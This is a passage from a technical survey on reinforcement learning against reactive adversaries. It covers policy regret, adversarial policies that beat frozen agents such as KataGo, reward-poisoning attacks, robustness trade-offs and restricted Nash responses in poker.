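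## What if the adversary reacts to the agent?

The opponents in the last section could react to the agent, but the benchmarks treated their behaviour as fixed. Such benchmarks can be seriously misleading when a different policy would have provoked a different reaction.

### What another policy would really have earned

Suppose an automated seller charges a high or a low price each day, and a regular customer who knows the seller's policy buys a little or a lot. Each cell gives the seller's reward and then the customer's.

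| | Customer buys a little | Customer buys a lot |
|---|---|---|
| High price | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Low price | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The customer buys a little if the price is always high and a lot if it is always low, so the seller earns 2 a day with high prices and 3 with low ones. Always charging the low price therefore earns more, but it also has higher external regret. Against the customer's large purchases, the high price would have earned 4, so the seller's external regret is 1 per day. If the seller always charges the high price, its external regret is 0, because the customer's small purchases would have brought in just 1 at the low price.

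Policy regret compares the agent with one fixed policy, assuming the adversary had reacted to that policy instead. Let $f_k$ be the adversary's response function in episode $k$, which takes all the agent's policies so far and returns the adversary's policy. Over $K$ episodes,

$$\text{PR}(K) = \max_\pi \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ V^{\pi,\,f_k(\pi,\dots,\pi)} - V^{\pi_k,\,f_k(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k)} \Big]$$

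External regret uses $f_k(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k)$ in both terms. If the seller's only options are the two fixed prices, always charging the high one has a policy regret of 1 per day and always charging the low one has none. Against an oblivious adversary, policy regret and external regret are equal because $f_k$ does not depend on the agent's policies.

In 2012, Arora and colleagues pointed out that an algorithm can "cheat" on external regret. Suppose some action always provokes the adversary into making every action equally bad in the next round. An agent that keeps repeating that action loses everything, but its regret stops growing because every competitor is assigned the same losses.

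The best play can have high external regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the adversary looks at the agent's last two actions. If they differ, the agent gets 0 whatever it does next. If they are the same, it gets ½ for repeating the action and 1 for changing it. Every 1 is followed by a 0, so no agent can average more than ½ in the long run. An agent that always repeats its action reaches that average, but its external regret is ½ per round, because a different action would have earned 1 each round against the same adversary moves.

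Arora and colleagues conclude that no sequence of actions can have low regret by both measures here. These payoffs don't support such a strong claim. An agent that plays each action twice in a row before changing also averages ½, while a fixed action would have averaged only ⅜ against the same history, so that agent does well by both measures.

### An adversary that never forgets

Nguyen-Tang and Arora begin with an adversary that responds only to the agent's first policy. In a simple version, the adversary identifies the policy that the agent is most likely to start with. If the agent does start with it, every later episode gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does. Otherwise, every later episode gives a reward of 1.

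An agent that starts with the wrong policy has no external regret, because no policy could have earned anything in the later episodes. Its policy regret grows by 1 in every episode after the first and reaches 999 after 1,000 episodes.

Choosing the first policy at random doesn't solve the problem. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary* (Dinh, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) describes an adversary that gives later rewards only if the agent started with a particular action. If the agent has at least two actions to choose from, there is at least one that it picks first no more than half the time. If the adversary rewards only that action, the agent loses at least half of all later rewards on average.

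An adversary with a long memory can also run a copy of the agent's algorithm. Against Exp3, Arora and colleagues let the adversary set each action's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 is about to choose it. Exp3 drifts towards choosing all actions equally often, so with two actions it loses about ½ per round. An agent that stuck to either action would lose almost nothing per round in the long run.

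### Why a short memory isn't enough

Nguyen-Tang and Arora next remove the adversary's memory altogether, which makes it oblivious, but let it change its policy arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The combination lock already showed how hard this can be. In their version the adversary switches between $L$ policies, and the agent's regret is at least of order

$$\sqrt{K\,(SA/L)^L}$$

until it reaches order $K$. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions in the problem from which they build the game. With $S = L = 10$ and $A = 4$, the factor $(SA/L)^L$ is about a million, so the agent has learned almost nothing after a million episodes. As with the lock, the adversary draws its policies at random and could do so before the first episode.

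The next assumption is that the adversary is stationary, meaning that it uses the same response function in every episode. If a stationary adversary has no memory, the agent faces an ordinary MDP. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore let the adversary see the agent's policy for the current episode and respond only to that policy, which they count as a memory of one episode.

The agent would have too many options to try if it treated each of its policies as one option in a bandit problem. The earlier example with 20 steps had about a trillion deterministic policies, so in a million episodes the agent could try only about one in a million of them. The adversary may also treat one policy differently from all the rest. In the proof, only the adversary's action at the last step affects the reward. The adversary chooses an action that gives a reward of 1 if the agent uses one secret policy, and an action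 that gives 0 if the agent uses any other. The agent learns nothing about the other policies by trying one, so its regret is at least of order $K$ until it has had time to try them all.

If the adversary reveals its policy after every episode, an agent can achieve low external regret. Knowing those policies doesn't help with policy regret, because the agent would need to know how the adversary would have responded to a policy the agent has never used.

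### Similar answers to similar policies

The last assumption is that the adversary is consistent. If two of the agent's policies do the same thing in a given state at a given step, the adversary must respond to both in the same way there. This rules out the secret policy, because changing the agent's action at the first step can no longer change the adversary's response at the last step.

If the adversary has a memory of one episode, the agent in the example with a trillion policies has only 80 responses to learn. What the agent learns under one policy carries over to others, as it did with hostile rewards.

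Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithm for this case, OPO-OMLE, estimates the transitions and the adversary's responses, then follows the policy that looks best under optimistic estimates of both. For large $K$, its policy regret is of order $\sqrt{H^5SA^2BK}$, where $B$ is the number of actions available to the adversary.

The agent could also ignore the adversary. The analysis assumes the agent uses deterministic policies, so the adversary's behaviour in a state depends only on the agent's action there. Averaging over that behaviour gives an ordinary MDP, just as it does for an adversary with a fixed rule. An optimal algorithm for ordinary MDPs has regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, which is smaller by a factor of $H\sqrt{AB}$, or 40 in the example if the adversary also has two actions.

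| Adversary | Why learning is hard or easy | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers everything | The agent can't undo its first choice | Order $K$ |
| Oblivious, changes arbitrarily | Old episodes say little about new ones | Can be exponential in the episode length, up to order $K$ |
| Short memory, fixed response function | One policy says nothing about another | At least of order $K$ until the agent has tried every policy |
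| The same, but consistent | Each trial says something about many policies | Order $\sqrt{K}$ |

A reactive adversary can therefore be much easier to learn against than an oblivious one. Regularity in the adversary's responses helps the agent, both over time and across the agent's policies. The result also allows small departures from consistency. If the adversary's responses to matching behaviour can differ by a small amount $\zeta$, the regret grows by a term of order $\zeta K$.

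These results assume that the adversary's actions within an episode depend only on the current state and step. If the adversary can remember the whole episode, its policy can be too complicated to learn against even if it never changes. In 2022, Liu and colleagues proved that such an opponent can simulate any partially observable MDP and force external regret of order $\min\{K, 2^H\}$.

### Waiting for the adversary to settle

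An adversary with a memory of $m$ episodes responds to a mixture of old and new policies after each switch. The agent has to keep a new policy for $m$ episodes before it sees the response to that policy alone, so every switch causes a delay.

For bandit problems, Arora and colleagues proposed repeating each chosen action for a block of $\tau$ rounds and giving the learning algorithm only the average result. With a million rounds and blocks of 100, Exp3 makes 10,000 choices. Its regret is of order 100 over the blocks, or 10,000 over the individual rounds. The adversary's delayed reactions can add at most another $10{,}000m$. The total regret is of order $K^{2/3}$, and later work showed that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general.

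If the adversary is stationary and consistent, regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ is possible even with a longer memory. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithm, APE-OVE, repeats each exploratory policy many times, discards the data from the first $m-1$ episodes, and gradually eliminates policies that look poor. However, its regret bound grows like $1/\sqrt{d^*}$, where $d^*$ is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches a given state and action at a given step. If that probability is one in 10,000, the factor is 100. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some dependence on $d^*$ is unavoidable but haven't proved it.

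*Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2025) extends these results to problems with too many states to list in a table, and achieves policy regret of order $\sqrt{K}$. The result requires a bound on a quantity related to the Eluder dimension, which roughly measures how often a model that fits all the earlier data can still make wrong predictions about a new policy.

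Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, covers agents that can't see the true state. The adversary's response must vary smoothly, so that a small change in how the agent appears to behave causes only a small change in the answer. The algorithm works in stages:

1. The agent finds all the models of the world and the adversary that fit the data reasonably well, and picks the policy with the highest value under any of them.
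2. It uses this policy for $m-1$ episodes without recording anything, so that the adversary can settle.
3. It then keeps the policy for at most $2^e$ more episodes in stage $e$, collecting data.
4. If the new data contradict the model that made the policy look good, it ends the stage early.

Over a million episodes, the agent needs only about 20 planned switches. Without the early stopping rule, it could spend a large share of all episodes on a policy chosen from a false model. Policy regret is again of order $\sqrt{K}$, and Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate. The result extends to an adversary whose memory fades by a factor $\gamma$ per episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a million episodes, the agent waits about 145 episodes after each switch. The planning step is intractable in general, even when the model is known.

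In a repeated game without separate episodes, even a short memory can have lasting effects. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma both copy each other's last move, a single defection can lead to endless retaliation. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a version of policy regret in which both sides respond to the history of play and the comparison policy can change slowly. In the paper's example, two Tit for Tat players each earn 0.6 per round, compared with 0.2 for mutual defection. External regret penalizes them because defecting against a cooperating opponent would have earned more, but the new measure does not.

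Liu and colleagues prove that low regret of this kind is impossible without some limit on how strongly both sides' behaviour depends on the past. Their limit excludes exact Tit for Tat, because one defection by the opponent changes the player's probability of cooperating from 1 to 0. A player that copies the last move 90% of the time can satisfy it. One of their efficient algorithms needs a much tighter limit. In a two-player game with two actions, that limit allows a player to copy the last move at most about 53% of the time.

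### Committing first

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a policy and the follower then chooses its best response. The seller is a leader because the customer knows its policy before buying. If the adversary always plays its best response $f(\pi)$ to the agent's policy $\pi$, the benchmark in policy regret is the most a leader can earn, $\max_\pi V^{\pi,f(\pi)}$.

Commitment can be valuable when the players' aims are not exactly opposed. If the seller and customer chose at the same time, the seller would do better with the high price whatever the customer bought. The customer would expect this and buy a little, so the seller would earn 2. By committing to the low price, the seller earns 3. The seller can earn almost 3.5 per day on average by committing to charge the high price at random on slightly less than half of all days, because a customer who has to decide before seeing the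 day's price still prefers to buy a lot.

In a zero-sum game, an agent that can randomise neither gains nor loses by committing to a strategy first, because the most it can earn as a leader is the minimax value. Policy regret therefore equals Nash-value regret if the adversary always finds the response that hurts the agent most. The algorithms from the previous section then apply, even if the adversary is not consistent.

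Self-interested followers in other games may not be consistent either. Suppose the customer decides today whether to subscribe, and the price of the goods will matter tomorrow. Two sellers with the same policy today will get different decisions from the customer if their policies differ tomorrow. This example shows that self-interest can make opponents inconsistent, although Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that it gives them a reason to be consistent. Arora's smoothness condition excludes this customer too, because it compares the agent's policies only by how they behave at the current step. It also excludes customers who switch abruptly from buying a lot to buying a little when the high price becomes more likely than the low one. It is an open question which followers allow efficient learning in general.

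### When the adversary is also learning

An adversary with a long memory may still be easy to learn against if it uses that memory to improve its own results. Dinh and colleagues assume that the adversary runs a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose external regret per round shrinks to zero. In their setting, the adversary controls only the rewards, the transitions are fixed, and the agent sees the whole reward function after each round.

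The two-box game shows why this helps. Over 1,000 rounds, an adversary running a standard no-regret algorithm gives away on average at most about 19 more rewards than the better of the two fixed placements would have. One of those placements would have given the agent at most 500 rewards, so no agent, including any fixed policy in the benchmark, can average more than about 519 in total. An agent that runs the same kind of algorithm is guaranteed at least about 481 on average, so its policy regret is at most about 37.

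The same argument works with many states. Any fixed policy would soon have met its best response, so it could not have earned much more than the minimax value. The agent therefore only has to come close to the minimax value itself, and an existing algorithm called MDP-Expert does so by running a no-regret algorithm in every state. If the adversary mixes $L$ reward functions, the policy regret over $K$ steps is of order

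$$\sqrt{K\log L} + \tau^2\sqrt{K\log A}$$

where $\tau$ measures how long the agent's starting position continues to affect where it is.

Dinh and colleagues note that the argument also covers other adversaries that converge to the best response to any fixed policy. One example is the adversary that puts the reward in the box chosen less often. Against it, an agent can have low policy regret and earn only about 500, even though alternating between the boxes would earn almost 1,000. Policy regret doesn't include this difference because it compares the agent only with fixed policies that have no memory.

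When both sides run no-regret algorithms, their policies can circle the minimax solution, as in adversarial training. Dinh and colleagues give a method that stops the circling if the agent already knows its minimax policy. Suppose the adversary in the two-box game uses box 1 60% of the time. In odd rounds, the agent chooses a box by tossing a fair coin, which gives the adversary no reason to change. In even rounds, it opens box 1 with probability 0.55, which leads the adversary to use that box less. The agent's bias toward box 1 shrinks as the adversary approaches 50%, and both policies converge.

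Another of their algorithms, MDP-Online Oracle Expert, starts with a few actions in each state and adds more only when the best response requires them. This can lower the regret if the minimax solution uses few of the available actions. A three-page follow-up, *A Summary of Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary* (Dinh, Mguni and colleagues, 2024), restates these results without adding new ones.

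The 2018 paper by Arora and colleagues gives a related result for games that need not be zero-sum. They call an algorithm stable if changing the other player's last $m$ moves would have changed its behaviour only slightly. If both players use stable no-regret algorithms, such as Exp3, both have low policy regret. However, policy regret here replaces only the agent's last $m$ actions before each round, and a stable opponent hardly reacts to such a short change. If the customer learned slowly in this way, a few days of low prices would barely change its purchases, so a seller that always charged the high price would have low policy regret by this definition. It would still earn 2 per day, although committing permanently to the low price would eventually earn 3 per day.

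## How do the trained policies fail under attack?

A reactive adversary is most dangerous when the agent can no longer adjust to it. Many deployed agents have a frozen policy, one that no longer learns. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

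Freezing a policy also makes it easier to attack, because the attacker then has an ordinary MDP to solve, as in adversarial training, and can use any standard learning algorithm. The attacker needs to play against the policy many times, but it doesn't need access to the neural network's internals.

Freezing a policy does no harm if it is a minimax policy. In the two-box game, no amount of study lets an attacker push the fair coin policy's average below 500. An attacker's gain beyond the minimax value therefore shows how far training fell short. The largest such gain possible is the policy's exploitability, and a trained attacker gives a lower bound on it, since a better attack may exist.

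### Winning by falling over

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies for simulated contests between two robots. The victim policies had learned by playing against older versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Each attacker trained against one fixed victim policy for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

In one contest, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, and the attacker won 86%. The attacker lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched. In sumo wrestling, where a fall means defeat, the attacker knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The attacker won 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents did.

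To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's real position from it. The runner's inputs always showed the blocker in a typical starting position instead.

| Blocker | Wins when the runner sees it | Wins when the runner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% at most |

The attacker therefore wins by moving in ways that change what the runner sees. This is in effect an observation attack carried out without access to the runner's sensors. Unfamiliar behaviour alone isn't enough, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

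Attacks were less successful in sumo between four-legged robots, where the attacker's joint positions make up 15 of the victim's inputs instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that more inputs make a policy easier to attack. But the two kinds of robot also differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall.

Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new attacker, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first had. It used a different method, lying down where the runner would trip over it.

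### Superhuman Go programs

The robots played worse than humans would, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with more skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

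The attacker also searches, but it uses a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. These replies act like chance events in the attacker's MDP. The attacker trained first against early, weaker versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented these early passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

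A second attacker, trained against the patched program, found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it loses the stones. The attacker won 97.3% of games against the original program at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer. Training the attacker used about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

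Amateurs can beat this attacker, so it doesn't win by being good at Go. A Go expert on the research team studied its games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot on a public server. The attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never trained against. Keeping a program's network secret therefore gives only partial protection, because an attacker can train against a similar one.

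### Three defences for Go

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games started from positions containing such rings. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a retrained network using a little search. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks from this retraining and two other defences. In the first, attacker and defender took turns training for nine rounds. In the second, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines local patterns to represent the board, with a vision transformer, in case the reliance on local patterns caused the vulnerability.

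| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Retraining, December 2023 network | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retraining, May 2024 network | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
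| Vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, then can't take one back because a rule forbids repeating a position. All the other attacks in the table use rings. To a human, they look like small variations on the first attack and are about equally easy to stop, but the networks didn't transfer what they had learned from one variation to the next.

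The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table rarely won at 4,096 visits, where the original attacker had beaten the undefended program almost every time. Learning to stop any one fixed attack also took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to stop them, which limited how many attacks the defender could learn from.

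KataGo is still being trained. Its volunteers added a stronger network in April 2026, but there appears to be no published test of it against a newly trained attacker, so the latest evidence on KataGo's defences is from the May 2024 network.

Wang and colleagues suggested that training with a population of opponents might work better. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several such methods with training a single player in another two-player game. Policies trained with a population were harder to exploit, but a new attacker eventually beat each of them more than half the time. Training against attackers that keep learning also helped language models in *GPT-Red* (2026), where it gave the best resistance to attacks that weren't used in training.

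### Why attacking is easier than defending

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the policy is frozen, the attacker's problem is an MDP, whatever the attacker interferes with. The paper divides each time step into four moments, at which the attacker can change the state, the observation, the action and the reward in turn.

The attacker's state is everything that has happened so far in the current step. After the second moment, for example, it consists of the true state and the observation. The attacker picks a false observation, and the frozen policy then determines the probability of each action. Each environment step takes four moves in this MDP, so the discount factor per move is $\gamma^{1/4}$, or about 0.974 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

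If the number of possible rewards is finite, this MDP is only polynomially larger than the original problem, so the attacker can find an optimal attack in polynomial time. The attacker may aim to minimise the agent's reward or to make the agent follow a chosen policy.

Defending against an attacker is a Stackelberg game in which the agent commits to a policy first and the attacker then responds. If the attacker can falsify observations, the game is partially observable, so the agent's best policy may need memory. McMahan and colleagues show that finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, including when neither side may use memory, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

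The attacker has an easier problem than the defender because it knows the true state and has to beat only one policy, while the defender has to prepare for every possible attack without knowing the true state. Committing to a policy first doesn't cause this disadvantage, since a defender that can randomise loses nothing by committing first in a zero-sum game. If the defender sees the true state and the attacker can't falsify it, finding an optimal defence against a purely hostile attacker also takes only polynomial time. The defender then doesn't need to randomise, because the attacker sees each action before deciding how to interfere.

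McMahan and colleagues illustrate this on a 10 × 10 grid with lava. The agent has 20 steps to cross from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and for each further step it stays there, and loses 20 each time it enters lava. The best undefended policy earns 3. The attacker can interfere only in two regions near the other corners. It lowers the agent's total to −100 by falsifying observations, to −160 by replacing actions, and to 0 by moving the agent to other cells.

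The optimal defence takes a path between the two regions and still earns 3. It loses no reward here because a safe path is just as short and the agent knows where attacks can occur.

### Steering an agent that keeps learning

An agent that keeps learning can correct its mistakes, but an attacker can also influence what it learns. McMahan and colleagues extend their result to policies with a limited memory by adding that memory to the attacker's state. For a learning agent, the memory includes what it has learned so far, such as its value estimates. The attacker's problem is still an MDP, but it can have very many states. An agent that remembers its last 20 observations, each with ten possible values, has $10^{20}$ possible memories.

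A simpler attack, like Yu and Sra's, lowers the reward whenever the agent departs from the policy the attacker wants it to follow. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same idea to agents with neural networks.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) proves that this can work against any learner whose external regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes $T$. Suppose that the altered rewards make every departure from the attacker's policy cost the agent at least $\epsilon$ on average. If its regret is at most $R(T)$, then

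$$\text{episodes with a departure} \le \frac{R(T)}{\epsilon}$$

With a million episodes, a regret of 1,000 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent departs from the attacker's policy in at most 10,000 episodes. In the remaining episodes, at least 99% of the total, the agent follows that policy and the attacker doesn't have to do anything. The attacker has to intervene less often against a better learner, because the learner's low regret is measured against the false rewards.

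The theorem applies to linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features of each state and action. The attack works if the attacker can make its policy strictly better than every alternative without changing the rewards that this policy receives. This is impossible in some environments, so they are safe from this kind of attack.

An attacker that adapts to the agent's progress can impose its policy much faster than one that uses a fixed rule. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares the two on chains of 3 to 12 states, counting the steps on which the learner doesn't yet follow the attacker's policy. This number grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain for the best fixed rule found, but only linearly for the adaptive attacks. Testing a learner against a fixed-rule attack can therefore make it look much safer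 than it is.

Learning during an attack can also harm an agent even when its rewards are accurate. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker removes some of an agent's actions in Leduc, a small poker game. A normally trained agent scored −0.58 when the attack began only after training, but −2.65 when it kept training under attack. Training with randomly removed actions didn't help much, with a score of −2.64. The agents learn by self-play, so part of the damage may come from opponents learning to exploit the missing actions.

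### What worst-case training costs

Training a policy to resist attack can make it worse in ordinary conditions, as with the half-cheetah that lost almost half its normal reward. Gleave and colleagues found that after their runner trained against both the attacker and an ordinary blocker, the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. A runner that trained against the attacker alone lost the ability to deal with an ordinary blocker.

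A defence can also reduce ordinary strength only slightly. With the rule against early passing, KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games against the version without it when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go has no fundamental conflict between ordinary strength and robustness. A perfect player in a winning position beats every opponent. An agent that normally works without an adversary may face such a conflict, because the best policy for normal conditions can differ from the best policy for the worst case.

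### Robust to one change, fragile to another

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, objects that hardened policies may be less robust than ordinary ones to changes outside the set they trained for. The experiments use Atari games, which the agent plays from screen images. Two of the policies were trained to withstand small, carefully chosen changes to pixels, one with SA-DDQN, which adapts SA-PPO's smoothness penalty to Q-learning, and the other with a similar method, RADIAL.

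Korkmaz then changed the images in simple ways that required no knowledge of the policy, such as blurring them or rotating them by a degree or two. The table shows the share of the possible score that each policy lost, where 0 means no effect and 1 means total failure.

| Game and change | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, brightness and contrast | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
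| BankHeist, blur | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| BankHeist, compression | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Pong, brightness and contrast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pong, blur | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Pong, compression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

These results don't show that hardened policies are weaker overall, because nearly all the policies fail and the clearest difference favours SA-DDQN, which blur hardly affects in BankHeist. However, the changes are as strong as in an earlier test, where they severely harmed ordinary policies, so hardened policies have little room to do worse.

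Varying the strength of the changes gives better evidence for the objection. When Korkmaz raised the brightness by 3.1 to 20 units, a hardened policy failed almost completely, while the ordinary one was hardly affected. Hardened policies also did worse over a wide range of other settings. Korkmaz suggests that as they learn to resist fine-grained changes, they become less resistant to coarser ones, such as a shift in overall brightness.

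These failures arguably don't contradict the guarantees of training against small pixel changes, since those guarantees cover only such changes. But that doesn't explain why hardened policies sometimes did worse than ordinary ones. A designer who wants to use such a policy outdoors, where the light changes all the time, would have to include brightness changes in its training and test for them separately.

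### How to test each kind of policy

Testing a frozen policy requires an attacker trained specifically to beat it. KataGo's first retraining, for example, stopped the original ring attacker but not a retrained one. A single new attacker may still miss weaknesses. In the nine-round experiment, three intermediate networks seemed to resist the attackers trained against them, but the ninth attacker beat all three, so the earlier attackers' training had probably stalled. Starting the training from different points can help. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early version of the ring attacker that hadn't yet specialised.

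The result of such a test should include how much computing power the attacker used, because a failed attack shows only that this much effort wasn't enough. Searching for situations in which a policy makes mistakes takes less computing power than training an attacker, so it can serve as a first check. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, for agents that play with or against others.

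An attacker facing an adaptive agent has to plan over the agent's whole learning process. Each of the attacker's practice runs starts with a fresh copy of the agent and continues until the end of the agent's deployment. The attacker should see what the agent has experienced so far, and its reward should be the agent's total loss over the run. It can then learn to do slightly less damage now in order to mislead the agent later, and to exploit delays in detection.

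This is practical for short runs, such as the 500-choice runs in Sasnauskas and colleagues' tests. It takes much more computation for an agent that learns over millions of steps, because every practice run includes all of that learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest defending Go programs by updating them while attackers are still looking for a weakness. An attacker could then deliberately lose some games to influence what the program learns, and a test against a frozen copy would not reveal this.

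## Can an agent adapt without giving up its worst-case guarantee?

An attacker that loses games on purpose can mislead only an agent that adapts. An agent that always plays its minimax policy is not affected by this tactic, but it may earn no more than its worst-case guarantee against an opponent it could easily beat.

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. The agent watches for 100 games while choosing each action a third of the time. Both players score 0 on average in these games, so the opponent can favour rock to mislead the agent without losing points on average. Paper would score 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per game against this opponent, so the agent plays paper for the next 100 games. It scores 40 on average if the opponent keeps playing the same way, but loses 100 if the opponent switches to scissors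 every game.

The agent could also move only part of the way towards paper. The table shows its average total over the second 100 games.

| Agent's policy | Opponent still favours rock | Opponent switches to scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0 | 0 |
| Paper in a third of games, equal thirds in the rest | 13 | −33 |
| Rock a third of the time, paper two thirds | 27 | −33 |
| Always paper | 40 | −100 |

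The third policy earns twice as much as the second for the same risk. It never plays scissors, which loses to rock, and it plays rock often enough to limit its losses if the opponent switches to scissors.

Updating the policy after every game doesn't remove the danger. If the agent always plays the best response to its counts, an opponent that knows this rule can predict each move and beat it. The history-dependent policy of Wang and colleagues, which explores and then exploits, also fails if the adversary changes after the exploration.

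### Planning for a model that may be wrong

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a way to find policies like the third one. Their restricted Nash response assumes that the opponent follows the agent's model $\hat\nu$ with probability $p$ and otherwise does whatever hurts the agent most:

$$\max_\pi \Big[\, p\,V^{\pi,\hat\nu} + (1-p)\,\min_\nu V^{\pi,\nu} \Big]$$

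Setting $p = 0$ gives the minimax policy, and setting $p = 1$ gives a best response to the model. In the example, the solution is to play each move with equal probability when $p$ is below 0.56, to use the third policy when $p$ is between 0.56 and 0.83, and to always play paper when $p$ is above 0.83.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy with the same worst case earns more against the model than the restricted Nash response. Suppose the restricted Nash response can lose at most $\varepsilon$ per game compared with the minimax value. The free part of the opponent makes it lose exactly $\varepsilon$, so another policy with the same limit would do at least as well against that part. If the other policy also earned more against the model, its total would be higher, but the restricted Nash response by definition has the highest total against this opponent.

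The agent computes the response by solving a modified game in which a hidden coin toss at the start decides whether the opponent must follow the model. Johanson and colleagues did this for a simplified version of two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They built models of seven poker programs, typically from 5 million observed hands each, and chose $p$ so that $\varepsilon$ was close to 100 units per hand. A unit is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player that always folds loses 750 units per hand.

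The table shows four of the programs. The first number in each cell is the average winnings against the program the policy was meant to exploit, and the second is the average over eight opponents.

| Program to exploit | Best response to the model | Restricted Nash response |
|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −129 | 85 / 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 / −142 | 582 / 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 / −148 | 293 / 46 |
| S1399 | 118 / −11 | 112 / 58 |

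The best responses win heavily against the opponent they were designed for and usually lose to the others. The restricted responses win less against that opponent but do much better against the others. However, a program close to the minimax policy averaged 56, higher than three of the seven restricted responses did. An agent that doesn't know its opponent therefore still has to find out which response to use.

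Johanson and colleagues tested agents that used a bandit algorithm to choose among four responses during matches of 1,000 hands. Against two unfamiliar programs, the agent with restricted responses won more than the near-minimax program did, while the agent with best responses did poorly.

### Checking each policy before using it

A restricted Nash response limits the worst case, but a designer who fixes $p$ in advance doesn't know what the limit will be. It depends on the model, which changes as the agent learns. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, therefore set the limit first and adjust $p$ to fit it:

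1. The agent starts with a minimax policy and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations.
2. It computes a confidence interval for each frequency, using a kind of interval that stays valid however often the agent checks it. A habit counts as real only if the whole interval lies more than 0.1 away from the minimax frequency.
3. It builds a cautious model from the smallest habits that the intervals allow, and computes restricted responses to it for different values of $p$.
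4. It calculates the exact worst case of each finished policy, and uses a policy only if its worst case is within the budget.

The last step doesn't use the model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings but can't raise the average loss per hand above the budget, even if the opponent knows the agent's policy and immediately changes its own.

Li and Huang tested the method against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc, the small poker game. Their method won 6.2 times as much as one that kept its minimax policy until the evidence justified full exploitation. Another agent used the same model and the same $p$ but switched at random between the minimax policy and a best response, like the second policy in the rock-paper-scissors table. An opponent could have won 2.04 chips per hand from that agent, compared with 0.15 from Li and Huang's.

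In a larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before the agent had confirmed any of its opponent's habits. The exact check also requires searching the whole game tree, which is impossible for full-size poker.

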